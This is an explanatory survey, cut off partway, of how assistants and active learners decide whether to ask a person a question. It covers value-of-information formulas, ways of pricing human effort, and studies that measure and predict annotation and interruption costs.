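# Charging for human effort when a system decides whether to ask

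## The decision to ask and the price of a question

A system that assists a person, or learns from one, often lacks information that the person could supply, such as which of two dates they meant, which of two drafts reads better, or whether a purchase may go ahead. A request for a label, a comparison, a clarification or a confirmation is called a query, and every query takes some of the person's time and attention. In the standard approach, which comes from decision theory, the designer gives each query a price in the same units as the reward for the task, and the system asks only when it expects the answer to improve the outcome by more than the price.

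The problem has become more pressing as people hand work to several AI agents at once. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which 40% of respondents said their organisations were scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. The paper gives the example of two coding agents working for the same person. One is building a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day. The other is building a checkout and needs to know whether a coupon and a loyalty discount can be combined. Both agents have stopped work and are waiting for that person to answer.

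The mathematics dates from the 1960s. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), Raiffa and Schlaifer used utility and subjective probability to work out how much data is worth collecting before a decision. Fienberg (2008), in *The Early Statistical Years*, credits the book with a large part in the Bayesian revival of that decade. In *Information Value Theory* (1966), Ronald Howard considered what a construction company should pay to learn the lowest rival bid before submitting its own. His answer was the profit the company expects with that knowledge minus the profit it expects without it. Eric Horvitz applied the same reasoning to software assistants in 1999. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes how his program weighed acting on its own against the cost of interrupting, the value of a dialogue and the option of waiting.

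### What an answer is worth

Suppose a person tells an assistant to book "the hotel from last time", and the records show two hotels, the Grand and the Station. The assistant assigns a probability of 80% to the Grand and 20% to the Station. The right booking is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. The assistant can book now or ask first.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write out the calculation for assistants built on language models. Let θ stand for what the person really wants. The assistant's belief b(θ) is a probability for each possibility, and U(θ, a) is the worth of action a if θ is the truth. The expected utility of an action averages over the belief:

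EU(a | b) = Σ b(θ) × U(θ, a), summed over θ

The value of acting now is the expected utility of the best action:

V(b) = max over a of EU(a | b)

Booking the Grand has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 = 8, and booking the Station 2, so V(b) = 8. Now consider a query q. Each possible answer y would turn the belief b into a new belief b_y, from which the assistant would again pick the best action. The value of information is the expected gain:

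VoI(q) = Σ p(y) × V(b_y) − V(b), summed over y

With a perfect answer, the assistant collects 10 whichever hotel is right. Booking the Grand without asking has an expected value of 8, so the answer is worth 10 − 8 = 2. Subtracting the price of the question gives the net value, and the assistant asks when that is positive. At a price of 0.5, asking gains 1.5. At 2, asking and booking without asking are equally good. At 3, asking loses 1, so the assistant does better to book the Grand and accept a one-in-five chance of being wrong. With several possible queries, it picks the one with the highest net value, updates its belief based on the answer, and repeats until no query has a positive net value.

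In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) use "value of information" to mean the total expected value after the answer, rather than the gain from asking. They then subtract the costs and compare the result with the value of acting at once, which is equivalent to testing whether the gain exceeds the costs.

The value of information depends on how much an answer helps the assistant decide what to do, not on how much the assistant learns. Asking about the person's favourite colour might remove a good deal of uncertainty but not help choose a hotel. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues make this objection to selecting questions by expected information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds that an answer, such as a confirmation, can have value without changing any of the agent's beliefs,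 because it gives the agent permission to do something it otherwise could not.

Whether to ask depends on the stakes as well as the assistant's uncertainty. If the wrong hotel is non-refundable and so costs 40, booking the Grand is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0. A perfect answer is now worth 10, though the assistant is as unsure as before. A rule that asks whenever confidence falls below some threshold would treat the two cases alike. Dong and colleagues show the difference in two guessing games that both charged 0.05 per question, where a correct animal earned 1 and a correct medical diagnosis earned 10. In the medical game, a rule that stopped at 90% confidence settled on a wrong diagnosis after nine questions, while the value-of-information rule went on to a thirteenth and changed the diagnosis. In the animal game, the value-of-information rule stopped after about eight questions with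 the right animal, while the confidence rule went on to the seventeenth.

That is one hand-picked pair of games. Across 20 combinations of task, model and price, the value-of-information rule matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18. In one of the failures, at a price of 0.20 per question, the rule scored −0.96 in the guessing games, while never asking scored 0. With accurate beliefs, the rule should not do worse than never asking on average, because it asks only when the expected gain exceeds the price. The model's own probabilities probably made its questions look more useful than they were.

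Whether asking is worthwhile also depends on whether the person can correct a mistake. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that earlier work on clarification usually assumed the conversation ended once the assistant acted. If the person can spot the wrong hotel and have it changed at a cost of 1, booking the Grand at once yields 10 − 0.2 × 1 = 9.8 on average. Asking first can then add at most 0.2, so a question priced above that is no longer worth asking.

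Both methods plan only one question ahead, as if the assistant would act straight after the next answer, because exact planning over whole conversations is intractable. They can therefore miss questions that are useful only in combination. For example, a person might stay at the Grand for summer work trips and winter holidays, and at the Station otherwise. If all four kinds of trip are equally likely, the assistant learns nothing about the hotel from the season or the purpose alone, but can determine it from both. An assistant using a one-step rule would value each question at zero and ask neither.

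*Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people themselves weigh questions this way. It used expected regret, which is how far the best available action is expected to fall short of what full information would allow. This equals the value of a perfect answer. In the first experiment, 125 participants took roles such as a bartender whose customer asks what drinks there are. They could list everything, list one kind of drink, or ask what the customer wanted. With a long menu, participants asked more often when they were unsure of the customer's taste. With a short menu, uncertainty made no credible difference to asking, and they just listed everything.

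The second experiment used instructions, such as fetching a pot from a kitchen cabinet. Participants rated asking as more likely when a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. They did not rate it as more likely when there was more uncertainty, such as three possible cabinets instead of two, even though expected regret is higher with three. People seem to follow the rule's general direction more closely than its exact calculations.

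### When the answer may be wrong

The formula for the value of information already allows for unreliable answers, since an answer that might be wrong shifts the belief less. The simplest case gives a rule that fits on one line. Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, study an agent that remembers a user's preferences and has to decide whether a contradicting statement reflects a real change of mind or text that an attacker has planted. They measure error by zero-one loss: a wrong decision costs 1 and a right one costs 0. Let e be the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, ε the chance that the answer is wrong, and κ the price of asking as a fraction of one error. The agent should ask only when

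e > κ + ε

Guessing produces an average error of e. Asking and following the answer produces an average error of ε, because the answer sometimes misleads, and adds the price of the question, κ. Asking is therefore better only when κ is less than e − ε. In the hotel case, e is 0.20. If the person gives the wrong hotel 5% of the time, the price has to be below 0.15 of an error, or 1.5 units of reward, compared with 2 units if the person were always right. If the person is wrong 20% of the time, asking is worse than guessing at any positive price.

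The theorem assumes that the two possibilities are equally likely before the agent sees any evidence, that wrong answers are equally common in both directions, and that the agent acts on the answer alone. Hossain and colleagues caution that an agent which combined the answer with its earlier belief might do better and so ask more often, but with two options and symmetric errors it would not. If the answer is more reliable than the agent's guess, the agent would follow it anyway, and if it is less reliable, the agent would ignore it, so asking would have no value. The assumption of symmetric errors is more worrying. If a person tends to say yes to whatever the assistant suggests, a "no" is much more informative than a "yes", and a single error rate cannot capture that. Hossain and colleagues also make clear that ε is an input to the theorem, so the theorem provides no evidence of how accurate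 real answers are.

### Four ways to charge for effort

The ask-or-act rule subtracts effort from reward, so a system needs an exchange rate to convert seconds or questions into units of task reward. Suppose the hotel question takes the person 20 seconds. At an exchange rate of 0.025 per second, the penalty is 0.5 and the assistant asks; at 0.15 per second, the penalty is 3 and it books without asking. The hotel task itself doesn't determine the right rate. When the reward is money, the person's wage is a rough guide, but most tasks have no such guide.

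Another option is to divide a query's expected information, or other benefit, by the effort it takes. This gives an information rate, usually in bits per second. A query that yields 1 bit in 4 seconds (0.25 bits per second) beats one that yields 1.5 bits in 10 seconds (0.15). This method requires knowing how long each kind of query takes, but it is attractive because it ranks queries without setting how much information a second of effort is worth. The ratio alone doesn't determine when to stop asking, because even the query with the best rate may yield information that isn't worth the effort.

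A cap or budget limits the number of queries. Hossain and colleagues' agent works this way in practice, despite the theorem. It asks when its uncertainty over what to do passes a threshold, which they tuned so that the agent takes at most one clarifying turn in twelve interactions. A system with a cap must know the limit and estimate roughly how many useful questions lie ahead, or it will use up its queries too early. A cap still implies an exchange rate, because whoever sets it implicitly decides how valuable a question must be to justify using the last query.

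Effort can also enter as lost time. Wang and colleagues charge for every period in which a task stays unfinished, with a heavier weight for more urgent tasks, and they keep three other charges separate. The total they minimise is the sum of:

- the delay weight of each task times the periods until it is complete
- the cost of a search times the number of searches an agent makes through existing records
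- the cost of a notification times the number of questions agents submit
- the cost of an answer times the number of answers the person gives

Separating notification from answering is useful when an agent submits a question, finds the answer itself and withdraws the question, because the agent has interrupted the person but has not used their time for a reply. To apply this scheme, a system must know how urgent each task is and how often the person is available. It must also express all four charges in one unit, which again requires an exchange rate.

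### Price and true cost

All of these schemes depend on the price, the number the system charges itself for a query. The true cost is what the query takes from the person in time, attention or annoyance. The price can differ from the true cost under the ask-or-act rule. Suppose the answer to a hotel question is worth 2, the price is 1 and the true cost is 3. The assistant asks and counts a gain of 1, but the person ends up 1 worse off. A price that differs from the true cost is misspecified, whether it is too low, as here, or too high.

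Dong and colleagues charge the same amount for every question, using values such as 0.01 and 0.05 that they chose rather than measured. They call modelling human cognitive load an open research challenge and defend the flat charge as a first approximation. That is fair for testing a decision rule, but their scores measure only how well the rule trades reward against a stated price, not whether any actual person would have thought the questions worth answering. A flat charge is also plainly wrong in detail, since a yes-or-no confirmation takes less effort than a written explanation. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives each format of feedback its own cost, derived from a model of the person's preferences.

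An assistance game includes the cost of asking in the definition of the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced this framework in 2016 as a cooperative game in which a person and an assistant share one reward function that only the person knows at the beginning. Part of the assistant's job is therefore to learn what the person wants. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' version, the shared reward is the reward for reaching the goal minus a communication cost, which covers reading questions, writing answers and receiving the wrong action. The user sets this cost and the assistant knows it. The price of a question is therefore assumed to equal its true cost to the user, provided users can put a number on their own effort.

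In active learning, a system that is still being trained chooses which examples a person, the annotator, labels, so that it can learn more from fewer labels. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) describes a typical procedure. The learner takes a pool of paired recordings of behaviour and predicts which recording in each pair the annotator would prefer. It then scores each pair by information gain and sends the top-scoring pair to the annotator. Information gain is highest when plausible versions of the model are each confident but disagree, which leaves the model as a whole uncertain. The score does not include the annotator's effort, so a comparison that takes a minute counts the same as one that takes five seconds. Yet part of that effort is easiest to measure in active learning, because the labelling software can record annotation time, the seconds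 an annotator needs to answer.

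## Measuring and predicting how long an answer takes

Most research on active learning measures effort by counting labels. If an active learner reaches a given accuracy with 500 labels and random selection needs 1,000, the researchers report that active learning halved the effort. That is right only if the average time per label was the same for both methods.

Examples selected by active learning often take longer to label, because the learner selects examples it is uncertain about, and people tend to be unsure about those too. Zhang, Strubell and Hovy (2022) make this point in *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* and conclude that the time people actually spend is probably the best measure of annotation cost.

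Tomanek and Hahn, in *Annotation Time Stamps* (2010), compared savings in words with savings in time, using news text for which they had timed every annotation. They trained a model to find the names of people, places and organisations. With randomly chosen sentences, it needed about 60,000 words and 13,000 seconds of annotation to reach a target score. With sentences chosen because the model's predictions for them had the least confidence, it needed about 32,500 words and 8,700 seconds. This reduced the number of words by 46% but the time by only 33%, because the chosen words took about a quarter longer each to annotate.

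A larger gap could eliminate the saving. Settles, Craven and Friedland found cases of this in *Active Learning with Real Annotation Costs* (2008), which used real annotation times from four domains: 1,984 news articles, 850 sentences that might contain speculative language, 250 email signatures and 1,500 images. In some domains, times varied so much between examples that active learning without regard to annotation time did no better than random selection. Some of the variation arose because annotators worked at different speeds.

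The logs also contained two kinds of noise. One was small variations from things like tiredness or a slow computer, which Settles and colleagues called "jitter". The other was pauses, which are more of a problem. If the phone rings halfway through an answer, the logged time includes the interruption, and the query seems to take much longer to answer than it did.

Despite the noise, a regression model could predict annotation times well in some domains after a few examples, and better than a simple rule based on document length. Using the predictions to choose queries was harder. Dividing the learner's uncertainty by annotation time did not reliably save time on the language tasks, probably because the two rise together. A long article likely gives the learner more to be unsure about and also takes longer to annotate, so dividing one by the other removes much of the reason to choose it.

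### Timing a single decision

Tomanek and Hahn built their timed data from MUC7, a collection of 1996 *New York Times* articles that researchers already used to test name-finding software. They took 100 articles about plane crashes, dropped two that were too long, and had two advanced linguistics students mark the names again. The students first worked through 15,203 noun phrases, averaging three words each, and then through the same text as 3,113 sentences, averaging 25 words each.

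The software highlighted one phrase or sentence at a time, and the students answered with keyboard shortcuts and never had to scroll. They worked without interruptions in blocks of 500 phrases or 100 sentences, and never for long stretches. The times therefore leave out much of what ordinary annotation involves, such as getting started, handling the software and growing tired. However, the software also shuffled the examples so that consecutive ones came from different articles. This may have increased the times, because Zhang and colleagues note that jumping between contexts can mean more reading.

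Even in these conditions, the times varied widely. In one block of phrases, a student averaged 1.37 seconds per phrase, with times ranging from 0.54 to 10.2 seconds. Only 23% of all phrases contained a name, which meant that much of the work was dismissing phrases at a glance.

*Timed Annotations* (Tomanek and Hahn, 2009), an earlier paper on the same data, examined which phrases were quick to annotate and which were slow. The quick ones were mostly pronouns and short lower-case phrases, which were unlikely to be names. Phrases that took 3 to 5 seconds were mostly hard. Times above 6 seconds were outliers that suggested distraction.

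Any cut-off for cleaning the log has to suit the task, and someone has to look at the slow cases to find it. Discarding everything above 6 seconds, as that result suggests, would fail on the same students' sentence times, which averaged about 6 seconds in some blocks. A cut-off that is too low removes the hardest queries along with the phone calls, so the estimated effort is too low for the questions where effort matters most.

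One of the two students sped up over the first nine blocks of phrases, after which their average times were close. They also slowed down on the same blocks. Tomanek and Hahn took this as evidence that time depends mainly on how hard the example is, whoever is answering.

This seems to contradict Settles and colleagues, but two linguistics students with the same training are a narrow sample. *A Cognitive Cost Model of Annotations Based on Eye-Tracking Data* (Tomanek, Hahn and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment on the same articles in which annotators varied widely. Twenty students with a computing background, who had never annotated text, all annotated the same 80 phrases. The fastest averaged 3.6 seconds per phrase and the slowest 18.9. Error counts per student ranged from 21 to 46 on 174 words that might have been names.

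These averages are not comparable with the 1.37 seconds above, because the experiment left out phrases with no possible name in them and its instructions put accuracy before speed. But the fivefold gap between people who answered identical questions is hard to dismiss. Using one time estimate for everyone may be good enough for trained annotators on a well-defined task, but it could be badly wrong for new users, so some predictors include traits of the annotator.

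### A formula for hourly cost

Ringger, Carmen and colleagues at Brigham Young University set out to turn such measurements into a formula in *Assessing the Costs of Machine-Assisted Corpus Annotation through a User Study* (2008). They studied part-of-speech tagging, in which annotators mark each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Annotators of various backgrounds and skill levels worked over the web, correcting tags that software had proposed. The researchers made some of the proposed tags much more accurate than others, to imitate a learning system that starts out poor and improves.

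Haertel, Ringger and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the Costs of Sampling Methods in Active Learning for Annotation*, give the formula that a linear regression produced from these timings:

h = (3.795 × l + 5.387 × c + 12.57) / 3600

Here h is the time in hours, l is the number of words and punctuation marks in the sentence, and c is the number of words whose tags need correcting. Each word or punctuation mark adds about 3.8 seconds, each correction adds 5.4 seconds, and each sentence adds a fixed 12.6 seconds. A sentence of 25 words with three wrong tags should take about 124 seconds.

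With no wrong tags at all, the same sentence should still take 107 seconds. The annotator spends most of the time reading and checking, so a perfect tagger would save only 13% of it. When a language model fills in the labels and a person only checks them, a better model therefore makes the work only a little quicker, provided the person reads everything. If the person starts to trust the model and skims, the time falls much further, but more mistakes get through, and a formula for time alone does not include them. The coefficients come from one interface and one group of annotators in 2008, so anyone who wants to predict how long it takes to check a language model's labels has to time that task afresh.

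Other kinds of help can also change how long an answer takes. *Tag Dictionaries Accelerate Manual Annotation*, a later study by Carmen, Felt and colleagues at the same university, tested a dictionary of the tags that words can take. When the dictionary covered more than 60% of the words, annotators worked faster and made fewer mistakes, whether or not English was their first language.

The hourly formula fits individual sentences poorly. It explains about 18% of the variation in time (adjusted R² of 0.181). Haertel and colleagues also report a standard error of 89.5, which is probably in seconds and would be large compared with a prediction of 124. The poor fit may partly reflect that the study pooled annotators of very different skill, while the formula has no term for the annotator.

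Haertel and colleagues then used the formula to compare ways of choosing sentences. They simulated the annotation with *Wall Street Journal* text that already had correct tags. Besides random selection, they tried choosing the longest sentences, the sentences that one model was least sure about, and the sentences on which a committee of three models disagreed most. The winner changed with the way they counted the cost:

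| Unit of cost | Best method | Choosing the longest sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences annotated | Uncertainty, just ahead of the committee | Does fairly well |
| Words annotated | Committee | Worse than random |
| Tags corrected | Random, by a small margin | Slightly worse than random |
| Estimated hours | Uncertainty adjusted for length, above 91% accuracy | Not compared |

The learner gains more information from a long sentence than from a short one, so choosing long sentences looks efficient when effort is counted per sentence. This advantage disappears when effort is counted per word. Counting only corrections penalises all three active methods, because they favour sentences that the tagger gets wrong.

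The method that needed the fewest estimated hours scored each sentence by how uncertain the model's best sequence of tags was, then divided that score by the sentence's length. It reached 96.5% tagging accuracy in 77% fewer estimated hours than random selection.

The 77% saving compares two totals that both come from the formula, not from hours that annotators worked. The formula's errors on single sentences largely cancel over thousands of sentences. A more serious risk is that the learner may pick sentences that are harder than their length and number of wrong tags suggest, so that the formula underestimates the time they take. In the MUC7 data, the chosen words took about a quarter longer than random ones. If the chosen sentences here took a quarter longer than the formula predicts, the saving would fall from 77% to about 71%. The advantage over random selection would still be large, but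 methods with close scores might change rank.

### Predicting the time before asking

A timer can measure how long a query takes only once it has been answered, but the learner needs an estimate before deciding whether to ask. Herde, Huseljic and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models*, point out that annotation cost may be unknown in advance when it consists mainly of annotation time. The usual solution is to train a second model on past timings to predict how many seconds a new query will take.

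This model can use only features that are available before anyone answers, but the hourly formula needs the number of wrong tags, which nobody knows until an annotator has checked them. Haertel and colleagues therefore estimate that number by multiplying the sentence's length by the tagger's accuracy. This looks like a slip, since the number of wrong tags depends on the error rate. For a 25-word sentence and a tagger that is 95% accurate, using the error rate gives 114 seconds, while using the accuracy, as the paper does, gives 235. The slip barely affects their comparison, because the tagger's accuracy is the same for every sentence in a round and longer sentences get higher time estimates either way. But a system that used the 235-second figure to decide whether to ask would count about twice as much annotator time as it should.

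Length is the obvious feature to use, and Tomanek and colleagues used eye-tracking to look for better ones. They sorted their 80 phrases by how complicated the grammar was and how rare the words were. In the group that saw whole articles, simple phrases with common words took 4.0 seconds on average, and complicated phrases with rare words took 14.2. Rare words also led people to look elsewhere in the article. For "Roselawn accident", for example, readers had to search the earlier text to find out that Roselawn is a place.

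They then predicted how long the two linguistics students took on each of the 15,203 MUC7 phrases. A basic model used the number of words and characters, along with simple facts about capital letters and punctuation, and explained 47% of the variation in one student's times and 46% in the other's. A fuller model explained 63% and 62%. It added features based on the eye-tracking results, such as the rarity of the words, the complexity of the grammar, the number of words that looked like names, and whether the phrase contained an abbreviation. A program can compute all of these features from unlabelled text, so the predictor takes no more of the annotator's time once someone has collected the timings.

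The model can predict answer times well even if its individual coefficients don't show how much time each feature adds. For one student, each word that looked like a name added about 0.93 seconds, which is plausible, but each additional word of any kind subtracted 0.30 seconds, which would be absurd on its own. The word coefficient is negative because the model also counts characters, possible names and grammatical units. All four counts increase with length, and the regression divides the effect of length among them in whatever way fits best.

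The next choice is whether to predict seconds or the logarithm of seconds. Annotation times are usually skewed, with many short answers and a few very long ones, and the long ones heavily influence a model fitted to raw seconds. Taking logarithms reduces that influence and rules out negative predictions, but predictions converted back to seconds tend to underestimate the mean. Suppose nine queries take 1 second each and a tenth takes 11. The mean is 2 seconds, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives only 1.27. A system that counted 1.27 seconds per query would account for less than 13 of the 20 seconds the person spent. The designer can correct for this by scaling the predictions up until their total matches the total recorded time. If the learner only needs to rank queries from quick to slow, the correction is unnecessary, because multiplying every prediction by the same number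 leaves the order unchanged.

The form of the model matters too. Zhang and colleagues list several studies that predict annotation cost using linear models, in which every feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount. A regression tree instead sorts queries through a series of yes-or-no tests and predicts the average time of the past queries in the same group. For the MUC7 phrases, the first test might be whether any word has a capital letter. If none does, the annotator can dismiss the phrase at a glance, and its length hardly matters. A linear model can represent this only if someone adds a term that combines capitalization and length. But a tree needs enough timings to fill each group, and it can never predict a time longer than its slowest group average, so it is a poor choice when new queries may be much longer than the old ones. Tomanek and colleagues suggest trying non-linear models as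 a next step.

### When an answer takes hours

The time for a three-word phrase is fairly easy to predict. *FOCAL* (Kokilepersaud, Logan and colleagues, 2023) records how long it took to annotate 126 traffic videos from Ann Arbor and Detroit. Annotators drew boxes around cars, pedestrians and other objects, and noted details such as whether a car door was open. They drew the boxes by hand on some frames, and the labelling software filled them in on the frames between. The logged times are in hours and include quality checks.

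Researchers often assume that the time needed to annotate a video grows in proportion to its length. In this data, the correlation with hours was only 0.21 for length and 0.31 for the number of boxes. Taken alone, length explains about 4% of the variation in hours, and the number of boxes explains about 10%. One reason is that the software can carry a box across many frames of steady traffic with almost no human effort, but a person has to step in when a pedestrian disappears behind a van. Kokilepersaud and colleagues also tried to pick videos of similar length, which may have lowered the correlation with length, because a feature that varies less can explain less. The lengths still varied a good deal, though, with a mean of 812 frames and a standard deviation of 368.

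Kokilepersaud and colleagues also found that, among the 20 videos that took longest, those with more objects took slightly less time (a correlation of −0.37). They conclude that complex interactions in the scene made these 20 videos slow. That may be true, but the figures are weak support for it, because selecting only the slowest videos leaves less variation in time to explain, and a correlation of −0.37 across 20 videos could easily be chance. The number of cars has a stronger correlation with time, −0.48, but it shrinks to −0.02 when calculated on ranks, so a few unusual videos probably produced it.

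They also tested selection rules based on features that might affect annotation time. The rule that took the least time alternated between videos with very little movement and videos with a lot. Over the whole experiment it used just under 500 hours of annotation, 113 fewer than the fastest standard method, for similar accuracy. The saving is hard to attribute to better prediction of annotation time, because movement and length had the same correlation with hours (0.21), yet the rules based on length chose some of the videos that took longest to annotate. The experiment had only 13 rounds, with one new video in each, so luck could explain much of the difference. The advantage also depended on the target detection score, since the alternating rule took the fewest hours to reach 0.525 but a standard uncertainty rule took the fewest to reach 0.6.

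### Judging a predictor

Researchers usually judge a predictor by how well its predictions correlate with the real times, or by its average error in seconds. Correlation shows whether the predictor puts queries in roughly the right order and spacing, but not whether its times are on the right scale. A model that predicts twice the real time for every query has a correlation of 1, yet a system that used those predictions to charge for human effort would turn down many questions worth asking.

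Correlation also depends on the mix of queries. Most MUC7 phrases contain no name, and many of those are easy to recognise from their capitalisation. A predictor can explain a good share of the variation just by separating these easy phrases from the rest. It might do much worse on the phrases a learner would ask about, because a learner seldom asks about the obvious ones.

An average error in seconds reveals a mistake of scale, but it means little without the typical time beside it. An error of one second is negligible for a video and very large for a phrase that takes 1.37 seconds. When times are skewed, the average error can also make the worse model look better. In the example of nine 1-second queries and one 11-second query, a model that always predicts 1 second has an average error of 1.0, although it misses half of the person's total time. A model that always predicts the true mean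 of 2 seconds has an average error of 1.8. Squaring the errors before averaging gives the second model the lower error, but it also gives great weight to the longest times in the log, some of which include interruptions such as phone calls.

The right test for predicted answer times depends on how the system uses them. To choose the quicker of two equally useful queries, the system only needs the predictions to rank them correctly. To decide whether a query is worth asking at all, it needs the predicted times to be right on average, including for the hard queries that a learner tends to pick. The designer can check this by comparing the total predicted and actual times for the queries the learner chose, after removing obvious interruptions.

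## Estimating the cost for a particular person

The same query takes some people longer than others, as the fivefold gap between novices in the eye-tracking experiment showed. A system can account for this by timing each person until it can estimate their pace. It has no timings for a new person, so it has to make a rough estimate from facts such as their first language.

*Estimating Annotation Cost for Active Learning in a Multi-Annotator Environment* (Arora, Nyberg and Rosé, 2009) tested how well annotation time can be estimated. Twenty students and instructors on a graduate course read film reviews, labelled each one positive or negative, and highlighted the passages that supported their label. They worked in five groups of four, and everyone in a group annotated the same 25 reviews. A review took 165 seconds on average. The times of two people in the same group had an average correlation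 of only 0.39, so a review that was slow for one person was often not slow for another.

Arora and colleagues based their predictions on features of the review, the task and the person. For the review, they tried its length, its number of opinionated words, its share of very common words and its average sentence length, and review length worked best. The task feature was the number of highlighted passages. The personal feature was a score for English: 3 for native speakers, 2 for people who had studied in English or had lived in the United States for a long time, and 1 for everyone else. They trained two kinds of regression model on four groups of people and tested them on the fifth, so the training data included no timings from the people whose speed was being predicted.

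| Features | Correlation with real times | Root-mean-square error (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.357 | 104.5 |
| Length and English score | 0.397 | 109.9 |
| Length and passages | 0.553 | 90.3 |
| Length, passages and English score | 0.626 | 88.4 |

A linear model with all three features, fitted to all the data, gives the time as

seconds = 0.021 × characters + 16.64 × passages − 41.84 × English score + 88.09

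For a review of 4,000 characters with five highlighted passages, this predicts 130 seconds for a native speaker and 213 seconds for someone with a score of 1. If that difference is real, using the native speaker's time for everyone would underestimate the other person's time by about 39%.

The evidence for the personal feature is weak, though. The rise in correlation from 0.553 to 0.626 was not statistically significant, and twenty annotators provide only twenty English scores to learn from. Native speakers were faster on average in every group that had them, but the other two levels did not differ reliably, so the equal steps in the formula are wrong. The number of passages, like the number of wrong tags in the hourly formula, is known only afterwards, so a system deciding whether to ask can use only the first two rows of the table. In those rows, the English score slightly improves the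 correlation but worsens the error in seconds.

### When people need different queries

Which queries are worth sending can also depend on the person. Baldridge and Palmer (2009), in *How well does active learning actually work?*, timed two linguists as they labelled the parts of words in Uspanteko, a Mayan language. The expert was a native speaker of a closely related language and had worked extensively on Uspanteko. The non-expert had experience documenting languages but no experience with Uspanteko, and used a dictionary.

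Each of them worked through 56 rounds of 60 clauses. The software picked clauses in their original order, at random, or by the model's uncertainty, with or without suggested labels. Each round included ten clauses for each of these six methods. The table gives the percentage by which each method reduced the model's error compared with taking the clauses in order without suggestions, averaged over the first 12,500 seconds of annotation.

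| Method | Expert | Non-expert |
|---|---|---|
| Random, no suggestions | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| Uncertainty, no suggestions | 14.2 | 19.2 |
| In order, with suggestions | 6.3 | 10.2 |
| Random, with suggestions | 10.5 | 18.6 |
| Uncertainty, with suggestions | 14.5 | 11.2 |

With suggestions on, the expert did better when clauses were chosen by uncertainty, and the non-expert did better when they were chosen at random. Without suggestions, both did better with uncertainty. Baldridge and Palmer conclude that the non-expert did best with random selection and suggestions, but in their figures the non-expert did slightly better with uncertainty and no suggestions.

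Their explanation is that uncertain clauses take longer to label and are easier to get wrong, especially if the annotator trusts suggestions in which the model has low confidence. The accuracy figures don't show that suggestions led to more errors, since the non-expert's labels on uncertain clauses matched the original ones 60.3% of the time with suggestions and 60.0% without. The study had only one expert and one non-expert, so the difference between them may be partly due to the individuals rather than their expertise.

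The case for measuring each person's time is stronger. The expert averaged 4.1 seconds per word part and the non-expert 8.0, so assuming equal effort per label would have hidden a nearly twofold difference. The two looked about equally effective when Baldridge and Palmer counted word parts, but the expert was clearly ahead when they counted seconds.

### Asking people what an interruption costs

Measuring an interruption in seconds leaves out annoyance and the trouble of getting back to work afterwards. Another approach is to ask people how much they would pay to avoid the interruption. Decision analysts in fields such as medicine already used this measure, called willingness to pay, for other outcomes, and *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (Horvitz and Apacible, 2003) applied it to office work.

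The Interruption Workbench, a program, recorded a person's computer activity, calendar, nearby sounds and head position while a camera filmed over their shoulder. Afterwards the person watched the video and marked each period as having a low, medium or high cost of interruption. They could then put a dollar value on each level for each kind of interruption, such as a phone call or an alert on the screen. The program learned from the marked periods to predict the cost level from the data it had recorded.

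For one person the predictions were right 73% of the time, against 53% for always guessing the most common level. For a second person the figures were 64% and 37%. These figures probably overstate the method's accuracy, because Horvitz and Apacible cut the recordings into two-second pieces and held back a random 15% for testing, so most test pieces had near-identical neighbours in the training data.

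The models did not transfer between people. The first person's model predicted the second person's level correctly only 28% of the time, and the second person's model predicted the first's correctly 32% of the time. Both did worse than always guessing the most common level. A model trained on three people did much better, at 55% and 66%, but its training data included the person being tested, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would predict a new person's level.

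Watching hours of video is a lot to ask. Horvitz, Koch and Apacible (2004), in *BusyBody*, replaced it with a small pop-up that appeared at intervals during the working day, announced by a harp. The user clicked "Busy" or "Not Busy", and could add how long they had been in that state. They could also limit the number of prompts per hour or switch them off for a while. In the background, the program logged:

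- typing, mouse movements, the windows in use and how often the user switched between them
- meetings in the calendar, the time of day and the day of the week
- speech near the computer, and location as judged from wireless signals

It used these to learn a separate model for each user, which gives a probability for each state of interruptibility I in light of the evidence E. The user states a cost C(I) for being interrupted in each state. The expected cost of interruption is then

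ECI = Σ p(I | E) × C(I), summed over I

One user put the cost of an interruption at one dollar when busy and nothing when free. If the model estimates a 70% chance that this user is busy, the expected cost of interrupting is 70 cents. A message worth 50 cents to the user should wait until that chance falls below 50%. Horvitz and colleagues designed this method for messages such as email alerts. A question interrupts in the same way, but its cost also includes the time needed to answer it.

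BusyBody learns only the probabilities. The user enters the dollar amounts, or a developer can replace them with a slider that lets the user set how costly an interruption must be before the system holds a message back.

Horvitz and colleagues report results for four coworkers after several weeks, when each had given between 470 and 2,365 answers. The models classified 87%, 70%, 85% and 71% of held-back answers correctly. The two people with the most answers had the most accurate models, but the percentages are hard to judge without knowing how often each person was busy. In a later study of BusyBody, people who received prompts at random times clicked "Busy" 73% of the time. Always guessing "busy" for someone who answered at that rate would be more accurate than the two weaker models.

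For new users, Horvitz and colleagues built a version that starts with a general model and gives more weight to a personal one as answers come in. This means the system doesn't have to choose between a shared cost estimate and an individual one, but it still has to collect the answers.

### The cost of learning the price

BusyBody's prompts, which are meant to find out whether people mind being interrupted, are themselves interruptions, and the four users told Horvitz and colleagues that they were somewhat annoying. In *Experience Sampling for Building Predictive User Models*, Kapoor and Horvitz (2008) therefore treated each prompt as a query with its own cost and compared four policies for when to send one. They recruited 44 people at their company, assigned each to one policy for two weeks, and analysed data from 37.

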